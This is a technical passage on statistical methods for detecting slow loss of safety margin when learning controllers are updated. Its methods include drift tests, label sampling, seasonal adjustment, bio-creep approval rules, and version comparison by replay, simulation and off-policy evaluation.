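*STUDD* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) uses two models. The teacher makes the real predictions, and the student learns to imitate the teacher on the same training data. An ordinary error-based detector, such as Page-Hinkley, then monitors how often the student fails to match the teacher, on the assumption that drift disrupts the imitation. In tests on 19 data streams, the method was competitive with existing detectors and more conservative about raising alarms.

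Neither method can detect the clogged filter, because every model receives the same loads as before. If the teacher is a controller that keeps learning, a frozen student could serve the same purpose as the frozen model copy described earlier, because its errors would also reflect changes in the controller's rule.

### Tests aimed only at harmful change

Podkopaev and Ramdas avoid the problem of harmless shifts by testing the error rate itself. They need true labels for at least some cases, though the labels may arrive late. From labelled data in the original period, they calculate an upper confidence limit U for the normal error rate. With 1,000 examples, U was about 2.5 percentage points above the estimate. During operation they keep updating a lower limit L for the average error rate so far, and raise an alarm when

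L > U + tolerance

As with the e-process described earlier, the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level however often someone checks.

The test allows the data to keep drifting. In one simulation, the share of one class rose from 25% to 85%, by ten percentage points every 200 examples, and the test consistently detected the harmful rise in errors. On photographs with three densities of artificial fog, the test consistently raised an alarm only for the densest.

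The reference U is fixed, which suits margin erosion, but early successes hold down the average error rate, as they do in DDM. Suppose the error rate is normal for 1,000 cases and then climbs by ten percentage points over the next 1,000. By the end, the average has risen by only 2.5 points, so a test with a five-point tolerance would not raise an alarm. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every step and responding to the first that signals. If each test has a false-alarm probability of δ, the mean time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ steps. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) also treats the problem as change detection and shows that the expected delay is shorter for larger increases in error.

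*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) adapts the test for use when there are no new labels. A second model learns to predict from the inputs which cases the first model will get badly wrong. The monitor raises an alarm if the share of cases flagged by the second model rises too far. The second model need not be accurate, as long as it ranks most of the bad cases above the good ones.

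Their guarantee against false alarms depends on the assumption that the share of all cases that are flagged but turn out fine does not, on average, rise above its original level. This assumption does not ensure detection. It can hold for the clogged filter, where the share of flagged days stays the same and the alarm does not sound.

In tests on four datasets, Amoukou and colleagues left some groups out of the training data and later reintroduced them. The monitor caught 83% of the shifts that the same test detected with true labels, and 11% of its alarms were false. These shifts all changed the inputs, which favours the method. On census data from different US states and years, it caught 48% of the harmful shifts, with 2% false alarms. Some of those shifts may have been too small to matter, because any rise in the model's error counted as harmful.

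Zhang and colleagues estimate the error rate from a few true labels and many supplied by another model. They calculate the rate from the supplied labels, then correct it by the average difference between true and supplied labels on the cases with both. With the clogged filter, the supplied labels would be badly wrong on high-load days, but the true labels would correct the estimate on average.

In the test with noisy photographs, each step had one true label and 15 supplied ones. The combined monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with about 800 for one that used only the true labels. In a similar test on a language model that answered questions, errors passed the tolerated level at step 280. The combined monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, and the one using only true labels did so at about 530. The supplied labels shortened the delay by about a fifth in the photograph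 test and an eighth in the language model test. The photograph test allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which would be too high for many plants. A few true labels seem to help much more than further refining a label-free monitor.

### How many labels to buy

A plant can buy labels by sending someone to look. Suppose a technician picks cabinets at random, measures each with a handheld thermometer and normally finds 2% of them too hot. To detect a rise from a normal rate p₀ to a higher rate p₁, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection, the number of independent checks is about

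n = [1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

| Normal failure rate | Rate after the rise | Checks needed | Time at ten checks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 69 | 1 week |
| 2% | 6% | 116 | 12 days |
| 2% | 4% | 391 | 39 days |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 8,030 | over 2 years |

An exact calculation adds roughly 10% to these numbers. When a low failure rate doubles, n is about 8/p₀, so random audits are a poor way to monitor rare failures. If failures should never occur, the rule of three can be used in reverse to choose the number of checks. For example, 59 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one failure when the true rate is 5%. An engineer who repeats the test every month also needs to allow for the repetition or use a sequential test.

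Recording the temperature instead of a pass or a fail provides more information from each check. If cabinet temperatures follow a normal distribution with a constant spread, a rise in failures from 2% to 4% corresponds to a shift in the mean of 0.3 standard deviations. Detecting that shift takes 67 temperature measurements, compared with 391 pass-or-fail checks.

How technicians choose the cabinets matters as much as how many they check. If they measure only the cabinets that the model flags, they never find the failures it misses. Twenty measurements in the same hour are also correlated, so they provide much less information than 20 spread over a month. Scheduled inspections are often more practical when staff must shut equipment down to see inside it, but if they inspect every Monday morning, they may only see the room at low load.

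Solozobov recommends checking true outcomes at intervals shorter than the longest time the operator can tolerate without evidence. If the room could warm by 0.01 °C a day and the operator will accept an unnoticed rise of 0.5 °C, the checks should be less than 50 days apart.

### Outcomes that the controller prevents

Audits show only what happened under the settings the controller chose. Suppose the controller always speeds up the fans when it forecasts a peak above 26 °C. However long the operator keeps records, they will not show what would have happened on those afternoons with slower fans. The forecast could be wrong by a degree without anyone noticing.

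Engineers can fill this gap with small randomised trials. On a random 5% of days forecast to be hot, the controller uses a slightly slower fan speed that engineers have already judged safe. Random selection keeps the trial days comparable with the others. If the slower speed raises the peak temperature by 0.5 °C, and the peak has a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, about seven trial days are enough to detect the effect with the same error rates as before. Collecting them takes about 140 days with a hot forecast. Detecting an effect on a yes-or-no outcome such as overheating would take far more trial days.

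A learning controller that already varies its settings at random provides similar trials if it logs the probability of each setting it could have chosen. Engineers can then weight each outcome by one over the probability of the setting used, so that rarely tried settings are not underrepresented in the estimate. A controller that always responds to the same readings in the same way provides no such trials.

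Each trial with slower fans uses up some of that day's safety margin, so engineers should stop the trials when the margin is small. They should use a simulator to study settings they would never allow in the room.

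## How can lost margin be told from seasons, load and operating regime?

The cooling example has so far left out weather and load. A real server room is easier to cool in January than in July, and customers run more jobs in some months than in others. Both affect the temperature even if the controller stays the same, and their effects can be larger than that of the erosion engineers are looking for.

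### A year of weather

Suppose the weather adds a yearly swing of ±1 °C to the daily peak, warmest in mid-July and coolest in mid-January. The controller starts learning in mid-July and, as before, raises the mean by 0.01 °C a day. After t days the mean is

24.0 + 0.01t + cos(2πt/365) °C

The weather term changes fastest in mid-October and mid-April, by 2π/365, or about 0.017 °C a day, which is faster than the erosion.

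| Date | Day | Added by the controller | Added by the weather | Mean daily peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-July | 0 | 0 °C | +1.0 °C | 25.0 °C |
| Mid-October | 91 | 0.9 °C | 0 °C | 24.9 °C |
| Mid-January | 182 | 1.8 °C | −1.0 °C | 24.8 °C |
| Mid-April | 273 | 2.7 °C | 0 °C | 26.7 °C |
| Late April | 284 | 2.8 °C | +0.2 °C | 27.0 °C |

From late August to early December, the mean falls by half a degree even though the controller adds 1.1 °C. An engineer who had only that autumn's records would think the room was gaining margin. Between early March and the end of May, the room would warm by 1.4 °C even if the controller never changed, and this warming would look like erosion at 0.015 °C a day.

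Comparing each day with the same date a year earlier removes the usual seasonal effect. But if the records begin when the controller starts learning, the first comparison isn't possible until day 365, and the mean reaches the limit before then, on about day 284, or on day 300 without the effect of weather. A plant with a full year of earlier records can make the comparison from the start. However, one July may be hotter than the last, so subtracting the effect of the actual weather is better.

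### Subtracting weather and load

An engineer can fit a regression to the reference period:

T = a + bW + cQ + e

T is the daily peak, W the outside temperature, Q the computing load and e the remaining variation. The engineer then keeps a, b and c fixed and charts the residual, T − (a + bW + cQ). If the coefficients are right, the residual rises by 0.01 °C a day, and the CUSUM signals at about day 47, as it did without weather effects.

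The precision of the coefficients depends on the range of weather in the data. Suppose the outside temperature swings by ±10 °C over the year, so the true b is 0.1. It also varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 3 °C. The standard error of b is about σ/(s√n), where σ is the standard deviation of e, s is that of the outside temperature and n is the number of days. Thirty summer days give a standard error of 0.03. By winter the outside air is 20 °C cooler, so the prediction could easily be wrong by 0.6 °C, equal to two months of erosion. A full year of data reduces that error to less than 0.1 °C.

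The reference period also has to come before the learning starts. If the engineer fits the regression to data from mid-January to mid-July, when the controller is already warming the room, the erosion and the outside temperature rise together. The estimate of b is then about 0.17 instead of 0.10, and the weather term absorbs nearly all of the erosion, so the residuals look flat.

### Evidence from bridges

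The most useful long records come from structural health monitoring, which uses permanent sensors to look for damage in bridges and other structures. Damage that makes a bridge less stiff usually lowers the natural frequencies at which it vibrates, but temperature also changes them. Shi, Worden and Cross (2018), in *A regime-switching cointegration approach for removing environmental and operational variations*, cite tests on the I-40 Bridge in New Mexico in which damage changed the first frequency by 2% to 6%. Other investigations put the effect of ambient temperature at 5% to 10%.

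The standard test case is the Z24 Bridge in Switzerland, a concrete highway bridge built in 1963 and demolished at the end of 1998 to make way for a new railway. It had no known structural problems, according to *Modal Identification and Damage Detection on a Concrete Highway Bridge*. Researchers monitored it for almost a year and then damaged it progressively in fifteen tests before the demolition, so they knew when the damage began, which is rare in a real structure. Peeters and De Roeck (2001) used records from the healthy bridge to model its natural frequencies as a function of temperature. They treated a frequency outside the model's confidence interval as a sign that something other than temperature, possibly damage, was affecting the bridge.

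A single straight line does not describe the Z24 Bridge's vibration well all year. In *On switching response surface models, with applications to the structural health monitoring*, Worden and Cross (2018) explain that the asphalt on its deck stiffened below freezing and changed how the bridge vibrated. They also found a change of regime on the Tamar Bridge in south-west England, where a regression on traffic alone predicted the first natural frequency well except during a few short periods of strong wind across the deck. Crosswinds above 25 mph made the deck vibrate more, while weaker ones had no significant effect.

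### A separate reference for each regime

The simplest way to allow for different conditions is to include them all in one wide baseline. In the server room, the yearly swing would raise the standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.87 °C. An alarm set three standard deviations above the mean would move from 25.5 to 26.6 °C, close to the limit.

Cross, Manson and colleagues (2012), in *Features for damage detection with insensitivity to environmental and operational variations*, tested a wide baseline in the laboratory. They sent ultrasonic waves through a composite plate, first at a constant 25 °C and then while the temperature cycled between 10 and 30 °C. After about 41 hours they drilled a 10 mm hole in the plate. When the baseline included only readings taken at the constant temperature, the monitor flagged most readings as soon as the cycling began. Adding temperature cycles to the baseline helped,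 but many readings from the undamaged plate still exceeded the threshold.

Separate references keep more of the sensitivity. For a reading x in regime r, the engineer charts

z = (x − μᵣ)/σᵣ

where μᵣ and σᵣ are the mean and standard deviation for that regime in the reference period. The standard deviation needs its own value because seasons can also change the size of the variation, as Shi, Worden and Cross (2019), in *A cointegration approach for heteroscedastic data based on a time series decomposition*, point out. *Covariate-Dependent Functional Principal Component Analysis for SHM* (2026) describes a method that lets both the mean and the covariance change continuously with the environment. It uses records from a Belgian railway bridge whose frequencies depend strongly on temperature, particularly during frost.

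A CUSUM of z should keep its running sum when the regime changes, because frequent resets can hide slow drift, as they would with the e-process described earlier.

Separate references need a lot of data. Twelve months and three load levels make 36 regimes, so a reference year supplies about ten days of data for each. The standard error of each mean is then 0.16 °C, which equals the erosion over 16 days. A regression uses the same data more efficiently if the fitted curve has the right shape. Engineers can also combine the two methods by fitting one line above freezing and another below.

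### Variables that share a season

Cointegration removes the season without measuring the weather. Two series are cointegrated if each wanders over time but some combination of them, such as

z = x − βy

varies around a constant level. Economists developed the method for prices that rise and fall together. Worden and Cross, in *On Engle-Granger Cointegration Using Treed Gaussian Processes*, call it arguably the state of the art for removing environmental effects from structural monitoring data.

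Suppose a second server room has the same weather but a fixed controller. The difference between the two rooms' daily peaks has no seasonal swing, so any lasting rise comes from something that affects only one room. If the remaining variation in the rooms is independent, the difference has a standard deviation of 0.71 °C, and a CUSUM calculated without noise raises an alarm at about day 62. That is 15 days later than with a perfect weather model, but the engineer can make this comparison without a weather model.

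On the composite plate, Cross and colleagues combined 50 measurements from each ultrasonic signal. Apart from a brief spike when the temperature cycling began, the result stayed within three standard deviations of its reference mean until they drilled the hole, then moved far outside those limits.

The Z24 Bridge was harder because a single linear combination of its first four frequencies removed most of the temperature effect but also smoothed out the effect of the damage. Shi and colleagues then sorted the reference data by temperature, tried every permitted split point, and fitted a separate combination on each side. Splitting at 0.98 °C gave the steadiest result. The new residual mostly stayed within its limits before the damage and shifted sharply afterwards. A version with three regimes, divided at 2.36 and 3.95 °C, was steadier still.

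This is good evidence that the method can separate sudden damage from weather, but weaker evidence about slow erosion, because the researchers damaged the bridge in steps. The reference data also came from the colder months, and the residual began to rise in the hot season, before anyone had damaged the bridge. Shi and colleagues suggest that the rise may have reflected chance or another regime that the reference data did not cover.

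Cross and colleagues note that cointegration works only if the damage does not affect every measurement in exactly the same way. If the same learning controller runs both server rooms and warms each by 0.01 °C a day, the temperature difference between them stays constant and cointegration misses the warming. At least one series in the comparison should therefore come from equipment that the controller cannot influence.

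### Changes that should not raise an alarm

Some harmless changes happen suddenly, as when a new customer moves in. Statisticians call these nuisance changes. Lau and Tay (2019), in *Quickest Change Detection in the Presence of a Nuisance Change*, describe a test that looks for a fault while allowing for a nuisance change at an unknown time. It uses four probability distributions. For a motor, f and fₙ describe vibrations from a healthy bearing before and after a change of load, and g and gₙ describe a faulty bearing under the same two loads. For each possible starting time k, the score is

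log [max(Πg, Πgₙ) / max(Πf × Πfₙ)]

The products cover all readings since k. The denominator uses the no-fault explanation that best fits the readings, considering every possible time for the load change and applying f before the change and fₙ after it. The test raises an alarm when the highest score over recent starting times exceeds a threshold.

A simpler method is to detect a change of load first, then look for a fault relative to the new load. But if the first step misclassifies a fault as a change of load, the second step uses the wrong reference and may never raise an alarm. On recordings from a real motor, Lau and Tay's test detected faults only one to four readings sooner than this two-step method, at 12,000 readings a second. The difference was small because the faulty bearings vibrated so differently from the healthy ones that every method detected the faults quickly.

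Their theory assumes sudden changes, but slow erosion is easier to confuse with a nuisance. Suppose nobody measures the load, and a new customer could warm the room by any amount, starting on any day. The step this causes can imitate much of the ramp caused by slow erosion. The best-fitting step starts a third of the way along and leaves one-ninth of the ramp's squared deviation unexplained. The first-order delay then grows by a factor of the cube root of nine, from 47 days to about 97. Measuring the load avoids most of this delay.

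### How adjustment can remove the loss itself

Adjusting for more variables does not always help, as can be seen in a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Weather affects the room temperature directly, while customer demand affects it through the computing load. The controller affects it through the fan speed, and the erosion happens along this third path.

Suppose each percentage point taken off the fan speed warms the room by 0.05 °C, and the controller slows the fans by 0.2 points a day. By day 100, the fans are 20 points slower and the room is 1 °C warmer. A regression that includes fan speed predicts exactly this temperature, so the residual is zero. The engineer has adjusted away the loss. (The same regression is still useful for finding a clogged filter.)

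Computing load causes the same problem if the controller also decides which room runs each job. The controller could then warm the room by sending it more work, and adjusting for the room's load would hide that warming. Adjusting for the amount of work customers submit would not hide it, provided the controller cannot influence that amount.

Separate references fail in a similar way when the controller chooses the regime. Suppose the room averages 24.0 °C in normal mode and 25.5 °C in economy mode. If the controller raises the share of time in economy mode from 10% to 70%, the overall mean rises by 0.9 °C, but neither mode's chart changes. To detect the shift, an engineer would also have to chart the share of time in each mode.

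| Variable | What determines it | Safe to adjust for? |
|---|---|---|
| Outside temperature and humidity | Weather | Yes |
| Work submitted by customers | Customers | Yes, if the controller cannot influence it |
| Load in the room | Customers and the job scheduler | Only if the controller does not schedule jobs |
| Operating mode | Staff or the controller | Only if the controller does not choose it |
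| Fan speed and valve opening | The controller | No |
| Speed of the servers' own fans | The room temperature | No |

The servers' own fans belong in the table because they speed up when the room gets warmer, so adjusting for their speed subtracts part of the warming. Worden and Cross took a similar risk on the Tamar Bridge when they added the deck's vertical acceleration to their regression, which made a straight line fit even in strong winds. They called this pragmatic but somewhat unsatisfactory, because the vibration is probably part of the bridge's response to the wind and not a root cause. If damage also made the deck vibrate more, the adjustment could hide some of that damage.

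Subtracting the effect of a variable can hide a real loss of margin, even if the controller cannot influence that variable. If electricity prices rise all year and the controller responds by running the room warmer, a regression on price would remove the resulting loss of margin from the residual. Weather also reduces margin, since a hot July brings the servers closer to 27 °C whether or not the controller has changed. Engineers should therefore plot the unadjusted distance to the limit beside the residual.

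### Conditions missing from the reference

A regression gives a prediction for any weather, including weather it has no data for. Gowdridge, Cross and colleagues (2022), in *A topological analysis of cointegrated data*, compared two models of the Z24 Bridge's second frequency, each trained on 1,000 readings. The model trained on readings with no large temperature change left the effects of temperature in its residuals, while the model trained on readings that included a large drop in temperature removed them. A monitor using the first model could have mistaken the effects of frost for damage.

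The monitor should therefore check whether current conditions resemble the reference before it judges the residual. One measure is the squared Mahalanobis distance,

D = (x − x̄)ᵀS⁻¹(x − x̄)

where x holds the current weather and load, and x̄ and S are their mean and covariance matrix in the reference period. Cross and colleagues use this formula to score unusual sensor readings, but it can score unusual conditions as well. It also catches strange combinations, such as a very high load on a holiday when the outside temperature is ordinary, if calendar information is among the variables. When D is too large, the monitor should report that it cannot judge.

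Operators who cannot wait a year for a full reference may do better to record the environmental extremes first. *Separating damage from environmental effects affecting civil structures* describes a method that uses two opposite environmental extremes as baselines and was tested on a simple truss and the Z24 data.

The operator's screen must show "cannot judge" differently from "no change". Krasnovsky's software monitor distinguishes the two and starts a new trend segment after each gap. In its trial, the direction of movement and the applicable limits were available for only 119 of 181 batches of reports. A plant monitor could also be unable to judge a third of the time, and a learning controller might increase that share by moving the plant into conditions in which it had never run. Engineers should track the share and treat a steady rise as a warning in itself. Until they have a suitable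 reference, they can watch the unadjusted distance to the limit and pause the controller's updates.

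## How should successive versions of a controller be compared?

Engineers can test two versions of a controller on the same recorded conditions, which avoids some of the trouble that weather and load cause when comparing temperatures. They still have to choose which earlier version to compare with.

Suppose engineers retrain the server-room controller every month, and each new version runs the room 0.3 °C warmer than the last. Before installing a version, they check that it runs the room no more than 0.5 °C warmer than its predecessor. Random variation aside, every version passes because the baseline moves with each update, and after ten updates the whole 3 °C margin is gone. If the engineers compared each version with the first one instead, the second update would fail because it runs the room 0.6 °C warmer.

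Comparing each version with the first is more practical than setting a stricter limit on each update. To keep the total rise over ten updates below 0.5 °C, engineers would have to limit each one to 0.05 °C. Because the daily peaks have a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, detecting a difference that small would take about 1,240 days of records from each version, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection. Detecting a difference of 0.5 °C from the first version takes about 13 days of records from each.

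### Bio-creep in medical software

Drug researchers call this problem bio-creep. A new drug can be accepted even though it is slightly worse than the existing one, and it then becomes the standard for the next. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the same process for diagnostic software that changes after approval. They scored each version on sensitivity, the share of ill patients it identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. A new version was acceptable if it was better on at least one score and no more than five percentage points worse on the other.

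In one simulation, the manufacturer kept proposing versions that were 2.5 points worse on one score and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating which score got worse. Two such changes leave both scores 1.25 points lower. The table gives averages over 50 runs of 200 rounds each.

| Approval rule | Versions approved, including the first | Final specificity | Final sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
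| Keep the first version | 1.0 | 78.7% | 78.8% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 9.9 | 71.9% | 71.5% |
| Compare with the first version | 2.2 | 77.8% | 77.9% |
| Compare with every approved version | 2.0 | 78.1% | 77.8% |

A learning controller can make the same kind of trade when each update saves energy and reduces the safety margin by a small amount within the tolerance.

Under the last rule in the table, a new version has to prove acceptable against every version approved so far, starting with the oldest. Each new proposal also uses up part of an error allowance, which keeps the expected number of bad versions approved by chance below 0.2 in any 15 rounds. A variant restores some of the allowance whenever a version proves better than the previous benchmark.

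Comparing only with the first version also has a weakness, because later versions can lose much of what their predecessors gained and still pass. In another simulation, the first version scored only 69.7%, and the proposed versions improved for 15 rounds and then alternately worsened and improved. The simulation ended at 74.9% on both scores under this rule, and at 79.9% under comparison with every approved version. In a server room where an early update had widened the margin, the first-version rule would let a later update narrow it again, which would be dangerous if the operator had come to rely on the wider margin.

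The stricter rule delays good updates. When every proposal was four points better than the approved version, specificity averaged 75.3% over the run under this rule, compared with 79.0% when the simulated regulator approved everything. The rule also failed when the ranking of versions changed over time. Specificity ended at 63.2%, compared with 77.2% for the first version left unchanged. A cooling controller that does best in January may do worst in July, so the test conditions should include both.

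Feng and colleagues deliberately designed the first simulation to produce bio-creep, so its results can't be used to estimate how common the problem is. They doubt that an automatic rule can control errors indefinitely without holding back improvements, and suggest that experts could review the software thoroughly every couple of years.

Some regulators already require comparison with an older version. The US FDA can clear a medical device if the manufacturer shows that it is equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has changed under a pre-approved plan, the new device must be compared with the version cleared before those changes. In China, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, a model retrained on new data needs a new submission if its performance differs significantly from that at the last registration. This keeps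 a large change from passing as a series of small ones, but a test with few patients might find no significant difference even after a large change.

### Comparing actions on recorded states

Engineers can store a fixed set of recorded states, each with its temperatures, load and weather, and calculate what every version would do in each one. Because every version receives the same inputs, seasonal effects can't explain differences between them, and engineers don't have to wait for new data.

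Many learned controllers choose their actions partly at random, so the comparison is between probabilities. Let π(a|s) be the probability that the old version chooses action a in state s, and π′(a|s) the probability for the new version. The total variation distance is

W(s) = ½ Σ |π(a|s) − π′(a|s)|

where the sum covers all actions. It ranges from 0 for identical behavior to 1 for no overlap. Suppose the old version chooses slow, medium and fast fans with probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and the new one with probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. Then W = ½(0.1 + 0 + 0.1) = 0.1, the amount of probability that has moved from fast to slow. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, which earlier measured evidence of a change in sensor readings, also works for actions:

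D(s) = Σ π(a|s) ln[π(a|s)/π′(a|s)]

Here it equals 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.058. Neither measure gives the direction of the change. Moving the same probability from slow to fast would give the same values but cool the room. Engineers should therefore also record the change in average fan speed.

The divergence also depends on how random the controller is. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ, D is the squared difference in means divided by 2σ². A difference of one percentage point in mean fan speed gives D = 0.02 if σ is 5 points and D = 50 if σ is 0.1 points. For a controller with almost no randomness, the plain difference in fan speed is more useful.

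Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured this divergence between controllers trained separately with the same algorithm. On 18 simulated control tasks, the controllers scored well but behaved very differently. In a running task, one started with a small hop, another by walking, and a third with a medium hop followed by a larger jump. The researchers reduced the divergence about a hundredfold by making each controller choose more randomly wherever its value estimates disagreed. Extra randomness alone lowers the divergence, so they also compared actions directly and found that the actions had become more similar. Their results apply more naturally to a controller retrained from scratch than to one that receives a small update.

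### A small average and a large change near the limit

Engineers usually average W over all the recorded states. Suppose a set of 10,000 states includes ten in which the room is above 26 °C. One new version behaves like the old one except in those ten states, where it no longer speeds up the fans. Its average W is 10/10,000, or 0.001. Another version shifts a harmless 1% of probability in every state, and its average W is 0.01, ten times that of the dangerous version.

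Real records may contain no such states. In the server room without drift, a peak above 26 °C occurs about once in 86 years. The wider the margin has been, the less evidence the records contain about how a new version would behave without it.

A learner's behavior near the limit can change even if it receives no new data from there. In a neural network, the same parameters determine the response to many states. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes how training on one batch of examples also changes the network's outputs for states outside that batch. A month of training on ordinary days could therefore change what the controller does at 26.5 °C.

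Engineers can address this by adding states near the limit to the test set and reporting the results for them separately. They can take these states from a simulator or past upsets, or create them by raising the temperature in ordinary records, provided that the other readings remain physically consistent with it. They should look at the largest change in each temperature band as well as the average. The test set will still lack some states because nobody thought to include them.

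### When behavior changes and the score does not

In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) studied how often learning programs change their preferred action while learning Atari video games. They compared the current network with a copy one update older. In a typical set-up, a single update changed the preferred action in about 10% of states. The median guess among more than 50 practitioners they surveyed was that this much change would take 1,000 updates. In Pong, each update still changed about 5% of preferred actions after the score had stopped changing.

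Many of these changes are harmless, since several actions can lead to the same result. They also largely cancel out. If each update changes the preferred action in 10% of states, ten million updates change it about a million times in each state, yet the first and last versions can differ by at most one action per state. In the cooling example, each monthly step is small, but the steps add up because they all go in the same direction. The size of a single update is therefore a poor guide to erosion. Divergence between successive policies is better suited to measuring how unsettled learning is, which is how *Scalable Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Batch Scaling* (2026) uses it.

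Controllers that set a fan speed on a continuous scale may change more smoothly than the Atari programs, which choose from a short list of buttons. Schaul and colleagues found much less churn with linear models than with deep networks. They attribute the churn to noisy updates in networks where one update can affect every state.

Updates to deployed medical software can also change individual decisions while barely changing the total. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, ran two versions of a commercial breast-screening program on the same 117,709 archived examinations. These included 200 from women whose cancer was found only after the screening had missed it. The old version gave 90 of the 200 its highest risk score, and the new version gave 89 the highest score. Between versions, 23 examinations rose to the highest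 score and 24 fell from it.

In machine learning, a negative flip is a case that the old version of a model got right and the new one gets wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) studies these flips in language models and finds no single signal that predicts them in all cases, so engineers have to run both versions and compare the results. *Alteron* (2026), a tool for testing text classifiers, compares versions using a fixed test set and stored outputs. In a preliminary trial, it flagged 16 regressions in 81 comparisons, some of them in versions that were better overall. For a cooling controller, a negative flip could be a simulated hot afternoon on which the old version kept the room below 26 °C and the new one did not.

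A new version can also make existing thresholds unsuitable. Codlin, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions*, tested a program that scores chest X-rays for tuberculosis. The newer version ranked patients slightly better but gave nearly everyone higher scores. At the old threshold, its specificity was 23.1%, compared with 45.8% for the older version. A new threshold raised it to 43.2%. Engineers may likewise need to change an alarm threshold after a controller update, but they should first check whether the readings shifted because the safety margin shrank.

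### Replay, simulation and shadow running

Comparing actions on recorded states is a form of open-loop replay. The new version calculates an action, but the next recorded state follows from what the old version did, so the small effects of the new version's actions never accumulate.

Suppose the new version cools slightly less than the old one at any given temperature, enough to warm the room by 0.02 °C an hour. In replay, the difference is 0.02 °C in every hour, however long the record and however strongly the controller corrects deviations. In the real room, the extra warmth accumulates until the hourly correction equals the shortfall. The room ends up 0.02/0.02 = 1 °C warmer if the controller corrects 2% of any deviation each hour, but only 0.1 °C warmer if it corrects 20%.

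Research on self-driving cars provides most of the evidence on this problem. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that replay evaluates a driving program in situations that an expert driver reached, while in use the program must handle situations that its own driving creates. *LaWanle* (2026) cites a test on 28 kinds of traffic event in which better replay scores did not reliably lead to better driving. The best of 20 learned programs succeeded in 62% of cases, and a program with hand-written rules succeeded in 81%.

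Replay can also hide a trade-off between efficiency and safety. *WorkIng* (2026) compared two driving programs in simulated roadworks. Their overall scores differed by only 0.02, but one covered more of the route by driving aggressively and the other broke fewer rules. Replay could not show this difference, because the recorded drive fixes how far the car gets. A recording from a cooling system likewise fixes the temperature, so replaying it cannot show how much safety margin a version gives up to save energy.

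Replay may be more informative for comparing successive versions of one controller than for comparing unrelated designs. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) cites work in which Waymo found a regular relation between replay error and failures in simulation within one family of designs, but the relation did not hold across families.

In a closed-loop simulation, each version's actions determine the conditions it faces next. Engineers can give both versions the same weather and load, start the room at 26.5 °C and see which one recovers. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) notes that closed-loop tests of driving programs are run only in simulation for safety reasons, and the same is largely true of deliberate tests near a plant's limit. The result depends on the simulator, and a controller trained in that simulator may have learned to exploit its errors. If engineers update the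 simulator, they should also rerun the archived version, so that a change in the simulator is not mistaken for a change in the controller.

In shadow running, the new version receives live readings and calculates actions, but the old version stays in control. This tests the new version on current sensors and conditions at no risk to the plant. It has the same weakness as replay, since the old version's actions still determine every state. Keeping two versions running also takes effort, and Codlin and colleagues think tuberculosis programmes are unlikely to do so. After the switch, engineers can run the archived version in shadow, like the frozen model copy described earlier.

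### Reweighting old records

Off-policy evaluation uses records from an old version to estimate the results of a new one. It gives more weight to the periods in which the old version happened to act as the new one would. As *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) sets out, the weight of a record with H decisions is a product of ratios:

w = [π′(a₁|s₁)/π(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π′(a_H|s_H)/π(a_H|s_H)]

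Suppose the old version chooses between slow and fast fans with equal probability, and the new one chooses slow 60% of the time. Each slow choice multiplies a record's weight by 1.2, and each fast choice multiplies it by 0.8. The average weight stays at 1, but a few records soon dominate the estimate. The average squared weight grows by a factor of 0.5 × 1.2² + 0.5 × 0.8² = 1.04 per decision, so n records of H decisions each are roughly as informative as n/1.04ᴴ records from the new version itself.

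| Length of each record | Decisions | What 1,000 records are worth |
|---|---|---|
| One decision | 1 | 960 |
| One day, hourly decisions | 24 | 390 |
| One week, hourly decisions | 168 | 1.4 |
| One day, decisions every five minutes | 288 | 0.01 |

A bigger difference between the versions makes this worse. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that the number of records needed can double with every additional decision. Other methods weight each reward only by the decisions before it, or weight states instead of whole sequences. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) shows that these methods do not always reduce the variance for records of limited length, although they help greatly under some conditions.

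Weighting the logged data also cannot show what would have happened after an action that the old version never took. Off-policy evaluation is therefore suited to cases where the effects of decisions appear quickly and the old controller varied its choices and logged their probabilities. It is nearly useless for estimating how a new version would erode safety margins over several months.

### Snapshots of a controller that never stops learning

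A controller that updates at every step has no distinct versions to compare. Engineers can instead save a snapshot every week, run it on the fixed set of states and compare its actions with those of an archived snapshot from the period judged safe. Because of churn, a single archived snapshot may be unrepresentative, so it is better to save several from that period and measure how much they differ.

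Suppose churn makes the average fan speed on the test states vary from one snapshot to the next with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, while the learner slows the fans by 1.4 points a week. The difference between successive snapshots has a standard deviation of 4.2 points, which hides the trend. But after seven weeks, the latest snapshot is about 10 points slower than the average of 20 archived ones, a gap of more than three standard deviations. If each point of slowing warms the room by 0.05 °C, as assumed earlier, the room is then about 0.5 °C warmer.

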